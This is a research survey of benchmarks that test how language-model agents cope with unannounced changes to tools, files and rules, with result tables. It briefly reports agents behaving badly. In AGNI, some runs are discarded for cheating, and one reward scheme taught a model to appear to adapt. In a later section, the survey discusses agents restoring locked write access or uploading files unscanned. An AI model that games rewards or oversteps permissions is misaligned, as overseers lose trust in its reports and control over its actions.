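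They also let agents use this kind of recovery during ordinary tasks, with a language model checking for errors. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, and EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs per condition, neither change is clearly larger than the variation between runs. A failed return can itself do harm. In one case, a terminal window covered the screen after the attempt, and the agent kept scrolling through a font menu that was no longer there.

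## Can a change target the assumption behind a known solution?

A fault tests an agent's ability to adapt only if it affects something the agent's solution needs. Suppose the courier replays a recorded route that uses three of its building's 20 corridors. If an evaluator closes one corridor at random, the route still works 17 times in 20, so the courier's success rate falls by only 15 percentage points, even though it cannot get round any obstacle. If the evaluator always closes one of the three corridors on the route, the success rate falls to zero.

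### Why arbitrary changes often miss

Many changes leave the known solution working. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts changes to small grid worlds by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes the best solution longer, for example when a door needs two keys instead of one. A delta changes its steps but not its length, as when the door needs a different key. A shortcut makes it shorter, as when the door no longer needs a key. An agent that fetches the key out of habit still gets through the unlocked door, so a shortcut cannot expose a memorised solution.

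Changes to language-model agents' tasks can miss their target in the same way. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) describes a request that contained the words "Japanese language (ja)". Deleting the code "ja", which a tool needed, had no effect because the agent could work it out from the rest. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed a tool from the agent's list in 19 trials with Hunyuan-3-High. Success fell by 5.3 percentage points, a net loss of one trial. Giving a tool a false description lowered success by 21.1 points, or four trials of 19. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a drastic change can reduce success less than a subtle one.

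Other changes allow a trivial workaround or make the task impossible. If an evaluator renames a folder, the agent can list the folders and see the new name. If the evaluator deletes the only copy of an input file, no agent can succeed.

An evaluator who knows every solution can break one route and leave another, as ToolMaze does. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) built questions that agents can answer through either of two separate sequences of function calls, and disabled whichever function the agent tried first. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) also blocks useful routes while keeping each task solvable. *CostBench* (2025) includes a proof that, once the tool that performs all n steps at once is gone, the task stays solvable as long as fewer than n − 1 further tools disappear.

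These methods need a complete map of the solutions, which nobody can draw for command-line tasks because an agent can combine hundreds of programs in any order. Singh and colleagues therefore start from solutions that have already worked. They published their method, Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI), in September 2026.

### Three versions of one task

A task in AGNI consists of an instruction I, an environment E and a grader G, which is a program that checks the result. Singh and colleagues compare three versions:

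| Version | Instruction | Environment | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | I | E | G |
| Changed | I | E′ | G |
| Disclosed | I, plus a note describing the change | E′ | G |

The changed environment E′ breaks an assumption that a successful run relied on, but the task is still possible. The disclosed version includes a note describing exactly what changed, with no advice on how to handle it.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) raised the question of whether a change that doesn't affect an agent's performance counts as a novelty. Singh and colleagues define novelty relative to a strategy, so a change counts only if it breaks an assumption that some successful run depended on.

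If P is an agent's pass@1 on each version, the adaptation gap is P_base − P_changed. The disclosed version adds two measures:

- Disclosure gain = P_disclosed − P_changed
- Recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

For example, an agent might score 90% on the base tasks, 60% on the changed tasks and 80% on the disclosed tasks. The gap between the base and changed tasks is 30 points, and disclosure recovers 20 of them, or two-thirds.

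### From a successful run to a read-only directory

Suppose a task requires a report, and successful runs write it to a directory called /workspace. GPT-5.5 performs every step below except running the grader:

1. Collect successful runs. GPT-5.5 attempts the base task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt passes.
2. Extract assumptions. GPT-5.5 reads the task, its reference solution and the eight runs, then lists what the solutions took for granted, with evidence. One entry is that /workspace is writable, which the instruction never promised.
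3. Propose changes. Assumptions can concern what the agent observes, how it can act, what it may do, or how the environment responds. GPT-5.5 suggests five changes for each category that applies, and AGNI drops duplicates and those that look impractical or unlikely to alter the agent's behaviour.
4. Break the assumption. GPT-5.5 makes /workspace read-only and writes a revised solution, for example one that restores write access first. If this version doesn't work, it gets one chance to repair it.
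5. Run both solutions. The original reference solution must fail and the revised one must pass.
6. Try the changed task afresh. GPT-5.5 attempts it eight times without any hint about the directory, and at least one attempt must pass.
7. Inspect the runs. GPT-5.5 checks that the change was visible and that every successful attempt responded to it. AGNI discards the task if any attempt cheated, even unsuccessfully.

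The fresh attempts in step 6 matter because the revised solution comes from a model that knows what changed, so it could contain information that no agent could discover. Such faults passed the initial checks in *LegoEnv* (2026), a system that generates practice environments. In one round, 4,662 environments passed, but for 28% of them a capable model produced no acceptable run in eight attempts. Some graders required a value that was missing from the request. The reference solution already contained that value, so only an independent attempt exposed the problem.

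Step 5 is a little weaker than the definition suggests, because it requires the benchmark's reference solution to fail, while the assumption may come from GPT-5.5's runs. The runs and the reference solution usually share assumptions, but a run that worked differently from the reference solution might still succeed in the changed environment.

The directory is read-only from the start, even if the agent discovers this only when it first tries to save a file. If the directory instead accepted one file and then locked, the agent's own observation that saving works would be out of date. AGNI contradicts only what the agent expected before it started. A careful agent could check the permissions first and avoid a failed attempt.

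The finished test sets contain 345 pairs of base and changed tasks. The changes are often less obvious than a locked directory:

- A setting stops Python's package installer from searching for packages, so repairing the installer isn't enough.
- A spreadsheet file repeats its header halfway down, and a script that skips only the first line treats the second header as data.
- The version-control program Git reuses an old decision about two conflicting edits, and so keeps the text that the user wanted to replace.

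### How seven models coped

Singh and colleagues drew tasks from three collections: Endless Terminals (140 pairs), TB-Lite (118) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87). Each model made five attempts at every task, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table gives the adaptation gap in percentage points, with the success rates on base and changed tasks in brackets:

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
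|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Kimi 2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |
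| Grok 4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |
| Average | 30.7 (84.1 → 53.4) | 26.0 (63.6 → 37.6) | 16.5 (56.2 → 39.8) |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three collections. The gap between original and changed scores can mislead on its own, because a model that solved few of the original tasks has few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Kimi 2.6 and Mistral Large 3 have similar gaps, but Kimi lost 17% of its successes and Mistral lost 68%.

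The changes also altered how the models ranked. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4 mini beat Kimi 2.6 by two points on base tasks but trailed it by 13 on changed ones. The same reversal occurred on Terminal-Bench 2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.20 also swapped places on Endless Terminals, but not in the other two collections.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in October 2026 with some newer models. They altered requests, procedures, background information and tool descriptions in 25 professional tasks from a benchmark called APEX-Agents. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6, while DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0. Yet DeepSeek had the smallest gap of the seven models on Endless Terminals. Coping with a changed computer may therefore be a different ability from coping with wrong information, although the two studies also ran the models with different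 software and reasoning settings.

Reasoning settings differed within AGNI's main comparison too. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini used high reasoning effort, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had reasoning switched off. Singh and colleagues varied the setting for three models on Endless Terminals. The gap again comes first, with the two success rates in brackets:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
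|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.0 (85.4 → 41.5) | 37.6 (91.4 → 53.8) | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.8 (75.0 → 22.2) | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 48.9 (84.2 → 35.3) |
| Kimi 2.6 | 17.4 (90.1 → 72.7) | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 21.0 (91.8 → 70.8) |

More reasoning clearly helped the two OpenAI models. GPT-OSS-120B's gap shrank by only four points because its base score rose too, but the share of successes it lost fell from 70% to 58%. Kimi's success rates were highest at medium effort.

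### Where agents get stuck

On Endless Terminals, telling the agent about the change recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across the models. The rest of the gap reflects how hard the changed task is to complete even when the agent knows what is different.

A vaguer warning may help less. By the same formula, the general warning in Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze recovered 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's loss on silent, permanent faults. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an agent given ToolMaze's warning still had to find the faulty result itself, whereas AGNI's note identifies it in advance.

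It would be natural to conclude that agents fail because they don't notice the change. To check, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the runs on changed tasks. Recognition means that the agent treats something as unexpected. Diagnosis means that it identifies the cause well enough to respond. Revision means that a new approach gets past the obstacle. The last row of this table is the ordinary success rate:

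| Share of attempts | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the approach | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models recognised the change equally often, so recognition doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 did twice as well. Grok's largest loss came between recognising the change and diagnosing it. Grok also repeated a failed approach in 41% of attempts, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5.

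For GPT-5.5, however, the main problem may still be noticing the change. It failed about a quarter of its attempts and never recognised the change in 19%, although some of that 19% may have succeeded anyway. It nearly always diagnosed the changes it recognised.

One TB-Lite task shows how hard a diagnosis can be without an error message. The agent has to count the log file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". AGNI stored the files in a different text encoding, which puts an extra zero byte between letters, so an ordinary search returns a count of zero. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 found the zero counts suspicious and repeated the search, but then submitted them. In another, GPT-5.4 mini looked at the raw bytes, recognised the encoding and counted correctly.

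All seven models succeeded more often when a diagnosis came before the revision. GPT-5.5 completed 96% of these attempts, compared with 68% when it revised without a diagnosis. For Grok, the figures were 64% and 20%. This doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the success, since some changes may be both easier to diagnose and easier to fix.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) also found that agents fail to act on what they see. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, they placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of attempts but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, agents saw a command that would reveal the answer in more than 90% of attempts but used it in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity. An agent might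 also ignore a file labelled as the solution because using it looks like cheating, so these figures are weaker evidence of poor adaptation than AGNI's.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed an altered task after passing the original. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. The researchers examined only failures, so the figure doesn't show how often the model notices a problem in general.

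### Training on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training could close the gap. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Each training set contained 8,000 tasks. The scores are for Endless Terminals:

| Training | Base | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
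| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Base tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| Half base tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 |
| Half base tasks, half changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |

Training on base tasks improved scores on both base and changed tasks but widened the gap between them. Replacing half of those training tasks with changed ones more than doubled the score on changed test tasks, with almost no loss in the base score. Qwen3-14B also improved on changed tasks, from 24.6% to 35.5%.

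Another training method, ECHO, did nearly as well on changed tasks as mixed training, without training on any of them. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. It raised Qwen3-8B to 68.7% on base tasks and 26.3% on changed ones. The resulting gap of 42.4 points is larger than the 28.6 points from mixed training mainly because the ECHO model was much better at the base tasks.

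Singh and colleagues then had the model label the purpose of every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels on the paired tasks raised the score on changed tasks from 29.5% to 37.9%. Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly was less useful. One reward scheme, which encouraged diagnosis and new fixes after a failure, taught the model to look as if it was adapting. The model tried to diagnose or revise within two commands of a failure 88% of the time, up from 32%, but the share of commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%.

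The training and test tasks were different, but AGNI produced the changes in both. Its prompts list typical patterns, such as replacing a familiar program with one that behaves differently. A model trained on thousands of these changes could learn which changes AGNI tends to make. On TB-Lite, whose base tasks come from another source, training on changed tasks raised Qwen3-8B's score on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. To separate general adaptation from familiarity with AGNI, an evaluator would need to exclude a whole category of changes from training.

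### One model in every role

GPT-5.5 solved the base tasks, chose the assumptions, built the changes and judged the runs, and it was also one of the models tested. This could bias its score in either direction. AGNI targets habits found in GPT-5.5's own runs, which should make the changes harder for it. But the test includes only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 solved at least once in eight attempts, so it leaves out any that only another model could solve. Comparisons among the other six models are therefore more reliable than comparisons with GPT-5.5.

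The changes do at least affect other models' strategies. In 90.7–99.0% of attempts on changed tasks, the agent used the tool, file or path that AGNI had altered. Successful attempts that avoided it were rare, at no more than 2.7% for any model.

The average gaps are harder to interpret because Singh and colleagues chose a mixture of changes with small, medium and large effects, as measured on two other test runs with weaker models. A different mixture would have produced a different average, so the 30.7-point gap on Endless Terminals is not an estimate of how much agents would lose when real software changes.

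Some pairs also differ in more than the intended change. In the Git task, AGNI rebuilt the project's history, simplified earlier versions and added a named shortcut to the lost edits. *HERA* (2026), a method for creating tasks that an agent should decline, requires that undoing the change makes the task possible again and that irrelevant differences leave it possible. Both controls would help here. In the Git task, an evaluator could turn off the reuse of old decisions, keep the rebuilt history and see whether success returned to its earlier level.

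Each AGNI task contains one deliberate change and allows at most 32 turns, so Singh and colleagues make no claim about several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. An agent that can diagnose a locked directory may do much worse if a tool is also missing, because each fault can hide the other's symptoms.

Their definition of success also leaves open whether the agent should have made the repair. If /workspace is read-only, restoring write access counts as adaptation as long as the agent completes the original task properly. But on a company's computer, an administrator may have locked the directory to protect its contents. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent must scan a file and verify an authorisation before uploading it. If the scanner fails, the agent can find another scanner or upload the file unscanned, and a grader that checks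 only for the upload would pass both.

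## Do agents notice rules that change without warning?

A rule can also change after an agent has learned it, so that the agent has to discount its own recent experience.

Psychologists have long used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to study whether people notice when a rule changes without warning. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) traces the test to a 1948 paper by Grant and Berg. A person sorts cards that differ in colour, shape and number, and the examiner says only whether each choice was right. Once the person has worked out the rule, such as sorting by colour, the examiner changes it without saying so. If the person keeps sorting by colour, psychologists call the resulting mistakes perseverative errors.

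### What to measure around a change

Five measurements describe how an agent responds:

- Success before the change, since an agent that never learned the old rule has nothing to unlearn.
- The immediate drop, which is the earlier success rate minus the rate just after the change.
- Time to detection, the number of attempts before the agent does something that shows it has noticed, such as trying another tool.
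- Time to recovery, the number of attempts before success returns to a level that the evaluator fixed in advance.
- The final level, at the end of the episode.

Suppose two couriers bring parcels to the same office, which moves to another door after ten deliveries. Nobody tells them. The table gives the number of successful deliveries:

| Deliveries | First courier | Second courier |
|---|---|---|
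| 1–10 (before the move) | 9 | 9 |
| 11–15 | 0 | 3 |
| 16–20 | 2 | 3 |
| 21–25 | 5 | 3 |
| 26–30 | 5 | 3 |

Both couriers succeed in 12 of the 20 deliveries after the move, or 60%. The first drops from 90% to zero, then finds the new door after eight failures and makes no more mistakes. The second drops from 90% to 60% and stays there. Their average scores depend as much on when the test ends as on the agents. If the test had ended ten deliveries after the move, the first courier would have scored 20% and the second 60%. If both had continued in the same way for another 20 deliveries, the first would have scored 80% and the second 60%.

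Some loss is unavoidable when a change comes without warning. If an office moves, for example, a courier that doesn't check the door before every trip will go to the wrong one at least once. Evaluators also need a matched control in which the office doesn't move, because agents can get better or worse during a long episode for other reasons.

### A robot hand with a broken joint

OpenAI took measurements like these before language-model agents existed. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a neural network that learned to control a robot hand in simulation, where features such as gravity and the size of the cube varied at random. The network updated a memory during each trial, but its weights stayed fixed after training, so anything it learned during a trial had to be in that memory.

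In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip a cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. After the 10th and 30th flips, the researchers either erased the memory, redrew the simulated physics at random, or disabled a random joint. Erasing the memory or redrawing the physics abruptly slowed the flips, which then sped up again. Disabling a joint sharply raised the failure rate, which then gradually fell.

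Erasing the memory is a useful control because nothing in the environment changes. The slowdown shows that the hand was relying on what it had learned during the trial, whereas a recorded series of movements would have been unaffected. Redrawing the physics caused more failures than erasing the memory, perhaps because the hand kept making movements that suited the old physics. The new physics may also have been harder on average, since trials with difficult physics were more likely to have ended before the 10th flip.

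Robot hands that lost a joint partway through never performed quite as well as hands that had the broken joint from the start. The researchers suggest that the network may have kept relying on outdated information in its memory, or that it had less time to learn about the damage.

Trials that end early can also make the hand appear to recover when it hasn't. Suppose half the trials have easy physics, where a flip takes 3 seconds, and half have hard physics, where it takes 6. The average just after a change is 4.5 seconds. If the hand drops the cube in all the hard trials over the next few flips, the average falls to 3 seconds even though no trial got faster. To avoid this, the researchers calculated timings only from trials that reached 50 flips and reported failures separately, so the timings leave out trials in which the hand failed before then.

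### Ninety turns with interchangeable tools

Ye adapted the card-sorting idea for language-model agents in mid-2026. In the main experiment, an agent receives one request per turn to arrange a meeting. For each request, it has to look up a free slot, gather details such as time zones, and draft an email without sending it. It has three groups of five slot-lookup tools, which differ only in their names and neutral descriptions. Only one group works at a time, and tools in the other two return a bare failure message.

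Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye makes three copies of the saved session:

- In one, A works again.
- In another, B goes on working. This is the matched control.
- In the third, C takes over, which has never worked before.

After turn 65, each of the two copies that changed splits into three in the same way, and these run to turn 90. All the copies of a session share their earlier successes and failures, so any later difference must come from the change or from chance. Ye ran 16 of these branching sessions for each of four models.

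A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working lookup tool and the support tools it needs, and takes no forbidden action such as sending the email. It can call failing tools as well. The table gives the share of turns 41–65 that each model completed:

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
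| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

The switch to C was the hardest for all four models. Compared with the control, GPT-5.5 lost 11 points, DeepSeek 28, MiMo 40 and Gemini 41. GPT-5.5 and MiMo lost almost no points on the return to A, but both had often kept calling A while B was the working group. An agent that never stopped calling A can pass this part without noticing any change.

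Ye concludes that the history before a change matters little. The results for B support this well, since the share of calls that went to B differed by at most six percentage points between its return after a spell of A and its return after a spell of C. C may be an exception. When C first worked at turn 66, after a return to A, instead of at turn 41, completion fell from 87% to 69% for GPT-5.5, from 66% to 44% for DeepSeek and from 39% to 23% for Gemini, though MiMo's rose from 60% to 68%. Agents may find it harder to reconsider a tool group that has failed for 65 turns than one that has failed for 40.

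### Dropping the working tools, or keeping them and hedging

Ye's main score is called set-shifting accuracy. For each stretch of turns after a change, s is the share of the agent's lookup calls that went to the working group. The score multiplies these shares:

Φ = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_K

An agent that always calls one working tool and one failing tool has s = 1/2 throughout. After three changes its accuracy is 1/8, or 0.125, even though it has completed every turn. GPT-5.5 came close to this, with an average accuracy of 0.14, but it completed 92% of turns on average in the last stretch before each of the nine endpoints. Most of its "errors" were unnecessary calls alongside a correct one. Ye calls this pattern retention.

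DeepSeek V4 Pro more often showed the opposite pattern, concentration, in which the agent settles on one group and leaves out the group that works. In one run it called only group A from the first turn, even after the working group changed to B and then to C. At turn 41 its reasoning included "All failed", but it then took an afternoon slot from the time-zone tool, although the request was for a morning meeting, and drafted the email. It did much the same for the rest of that stretch and never tried C.

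An agent that leaves out the working group is perseverating only if it had learned the previous rule. In turns 36–40, DeepSeek sent at least 80% of its calls to B in 12 of its 16 runs. Whenever it left out C in those runs, it went back to B, which is the classic mistake in card-sorting tests. MiMo reached 80% in only two runs. Because it had rarely settled on B, its trouble with C is little evidence that it struggled to abandon B.

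Hedging can also hide whether an agent has noticed anything. A script that called a tool from each of the three groups on every turn, along with every support tool, would complete 100% of turns without reading any results. Its accuracy after three changes would be 1/27, or about 0.04. GPT-5.5 was not following such a script, since it used the same combination of groups throughout a stretch only 9% of the time, compared with 50–66% for the other models. Hedging was still a reasonable choice, because nobody had told the agents that extra calls counted against them.

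### Telling the agent to switch

Ye then added an instruction to keep using whichever tool last succeeded, switch groups as soon as it fails, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The table compares eight runs per model with this instruction to the original 16:

| Model | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction | Turns that left out C, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
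| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |

GPT-5.5's sixfold gain exaggerates its improvement, because the model was already completing most turns and the instruction forbids the mixing that lowers the accuracy score. The last column is better evidence of adaptation. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek always included C when it was the working group, so they evidently could find it. The instruction barely helped the other two models, and MiMo left out C more often with it than without it.

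More informative error messages helped less than the instruction did. When failing tools returned errors stating that they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's accuracy on one route went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek's also barely changed. With only four or five runs per model, the test could have missed a moderate benefit, but it showed no effect close to the size of the instruction's.

GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo showed broadly the same patterns when Ye ran each of them four times in a different agent program. In six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99% of turns after the switch from B to C, mostly by hedging, as GPT-5.5 did.

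In all these tests a tool either always works or always fails, so one failure is enough to show that its group has stopped working. Real tools also fail occasionally for no lasting reason. Suppose a tool normally works nine times in ten, never works after a change, and has a 4% chance of having just changed. After one failure, the probability of a change is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 29%

After two failures in a row, it is 81%. An agent that switched at the first failure would usually abandon a good tool. Ye suggests that future tests make reliability uncertain in this way.

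### When the only signal is a worse result

In Wang, Lai and colleagues' *AdaExploreBench* (October 2026), the agent's decisions start to earn less, but no tool breaks and no error message appears.

Each of the 256 episodes gives the agent a role in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. For each case, the agent sees eight numbers and chooses one of four actions of increasing strength. For a security alert, the actions might range from ignoring it to shutting down a server. A hidden rule uses some of the numbers to determine how much each action earns.

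An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can create up to 16 test cases and see what each of the four actions would earn. After batch 5, 6 or 7, the rule changes in two ways. One of the numbers it depends on is replaced by another, and the effect of a different number is reversed, so a high value that used to call for a stronger action now calls for a weaker one.

Wang and colleagues score decisions by calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit for actions that are nearly the best. The score is (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the agent's average credit and b is the average credit for choosing at random, so random choice scores 0% and a perfect agent scores 100%. An agent with p = 0.7 and b = 0.4 scores 50%.

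The next table gives the five best models. Change recognition measures how well the agent's descriptions of the rule before and after the change matched what had really changed. Repeated tests are cases from before the change that the agent tried again afterwards:

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Repeated tests per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 10.3 |
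| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 0.7 |

Among the six models that had learned a useful amount before the change, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. All six recovered partially, but over the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

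Some of that remaining loss may have a cause other than the rule change. GPT-6 Sol was among the six models that ended well below their earlier level, but its score for the whole episode was almost the same in a control setting where the rule never changed. Perhaps its performance also declines late in a long episode when the rule stays the same. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, scored 14.7 points higher without the change, and models scored 6.2 points higher on average.

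An agent can detect the change directly by repeating an old test. The same case always earns the same amounts under a given rule, so a different result proves that the rule has changed. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one test per episode on average, and it gave the same description of the rule before and after the change in 65.6% of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could compare. A given model tended to recognise the change better in episodes where it repeated more tests (rank correlation 0.37).

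DeepSeek repeated more tests than Gemini but recognised fewer changes, so an agent must also draw the right conclusion from the results. Forcing agents to run more tests lowered average accuracy by two points. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points when the researchers instead left past cases and their results in view. Wang and colleagues infer that agents choose uninformative tests, though they did not measure test quality directly.

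Agents noticed more easily that a new number mattered than that a familiar one had reversed its effect. They fully identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, while the opposite happened in 4.1%.

### Winning before the change arrives

An episode can contain many changes and still show little about whether an agent adapts. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) tested five models on a grid game. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but sees only the 25 squares around it, sometimes incorrectly. Every 25 steps the "weather" can change, which affects how reliably actions work and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps the agent may land on another part of the map, and every 100 steps its movement or sensing can get worse.

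On the smallest grid, six squares by six, Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of its 50 games, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each won 48%, GPT-5 mini won 34% and Qwen3-235B won 2%. On the largest grid, ten by ten, Gemini 3 Pro again had the best score, 38%.

However, the four stronger models won on the smallest grid in an average of only 23 to 43 steps. A typical win therefore came before the first jump across the map and long before the agent's own abilities changed. GPT-5 mini's wins averaged 23 steps, so many must have come before the first change of weather. A fast agent can avoid most of the changes, so its wins show little about how it would have coped with them. On the largest grid, wins took 42 to 85 steps on average, which leaves time for more changes, but most wins still came before step 100.

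The changes were also partly signalled. The instructions included a warning that the environment could shift, and some events in the agent's log were marked "ENV SHIFT". Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did not measure success just before and after each change, so we can't tell from their results whether an agent failed to notice a change or noticed it and chose badly.

Some changes may have helped. With the other disturbances switched off, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped to another part of the map every ten steps, possibly because the jumps showed it more of the grid. Each setting had only five games, so this could also be luck.

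### Events that arrive while the agent works

Besides unannounced rule changes, an assistant has to deal with news that reaches it openly but at an awkward moment. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated phone that has 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The clock keeps running while the model thinks, so new events can arrive before it has finished. Software passes important notifications to the agent before its next step and filters out minor ones.

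In an example from a presentation of *Gaia2*, the user wants a call with Kaitlyn tomorrow at nine and one with Adelaide on Friday at eight, and explains what to do if either cancels or reschedules. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to Friday at nine. The agent has to update the calendar and ask Adelaide for a new time. It knows that plans may change and receives a message when they do, so the task is more a test of whether it can revise its work correctly than of whether it can detect a hidden change.

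The best 2025 model on these Adaptability tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking, completed 42.1%. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort completed 40.4%, compared with 79.6% of tasks that only required searching for information. Even in June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* listed no results later than September 2025, but Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *SCLATE*, ran newer models on the same 800 core tasks and published the results in October. Claude Sonnet 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, scored as follows:

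| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Search for information | 92.5% |
| Carry out a series of actions | 81.9% |
| Adapt to events | 37.5% |

The last two rows cover different tasks, so the large gap between them is not a difference in adaptation. The software around the model may also affect results. Sonnet 5 completed 26.9% and 28.8% of the Adaptability tasks in two other agent programs, although with 160 tasks, chance could occasionally produce differences about this large.

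That software also determines when an agent can notice an event. Jung and colleagues describe a task in which four events arrived within 1.2 seconds. The first started a new turn, and the other three waited in a queue until Claude Code finished a step. Across all of Claude Code's Gaia2 runs, only 36% of notifications reached it mid-turn.

How soon an agent detects a change and recovers can therefore depend on how long it spends thinking as well as on how many attempts it makes. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort completed none of a separate set of Gaia2 tasks with deadlines, such as ordering a taxi if nobody replies within three minutes. It completed 34.4% when Froger and colleagues stopped the simulated clock while the model was thinking.

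## Does failure after a change prove memorisation?

GPT-5 scored zero on Gaia2's deadline tasks because it was too slow, since it did much better when the clock was stopped. When an agent fails after evaluators change a task, they have to rule out causes like slowness before they blame memorisation.

The inference usually runs as follows:

1. The agent passed the original task.
2. The changed version needs the same ability.
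3. The agent could find out about the change.
4. It failed the changed version.
5. Its success on the original therefore came from a memorised strategy.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of language models that write code, proposes a related hypothesis that small random changes make a model's performance collapse on memorised text but decline gradually on other text. It illustrates this by comparing GPT-4o's completions of a Shakespeare poem and of a BBC text that could not have been in the model's training data. Collapse after a change is weaker evidence of memorisation in agents, because corrupting a few characters of a poem leaves the right continuation unchanged, whereas an agent whose tool has broken must do something the original task never required.

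All four premises can be true of an agent that has memorised nothing. The changed task may be harder in some other way, or the agent may have run out of steps. It may never have looked at the evidence of the change, or may not have known how to repair the damage. It may also have failed by chance.

### Harder tasks and smaller budgets

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,106 new tasks whose tools have faults such as timeouts, renamed fields or results that conflict with another tool's. Software and human reviewers confirmed that each task could still be solved. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points lower with the faults than without them. The models can hardly have memorised solutions to new tasks, so a large drop can occur without any memorisation of the test.

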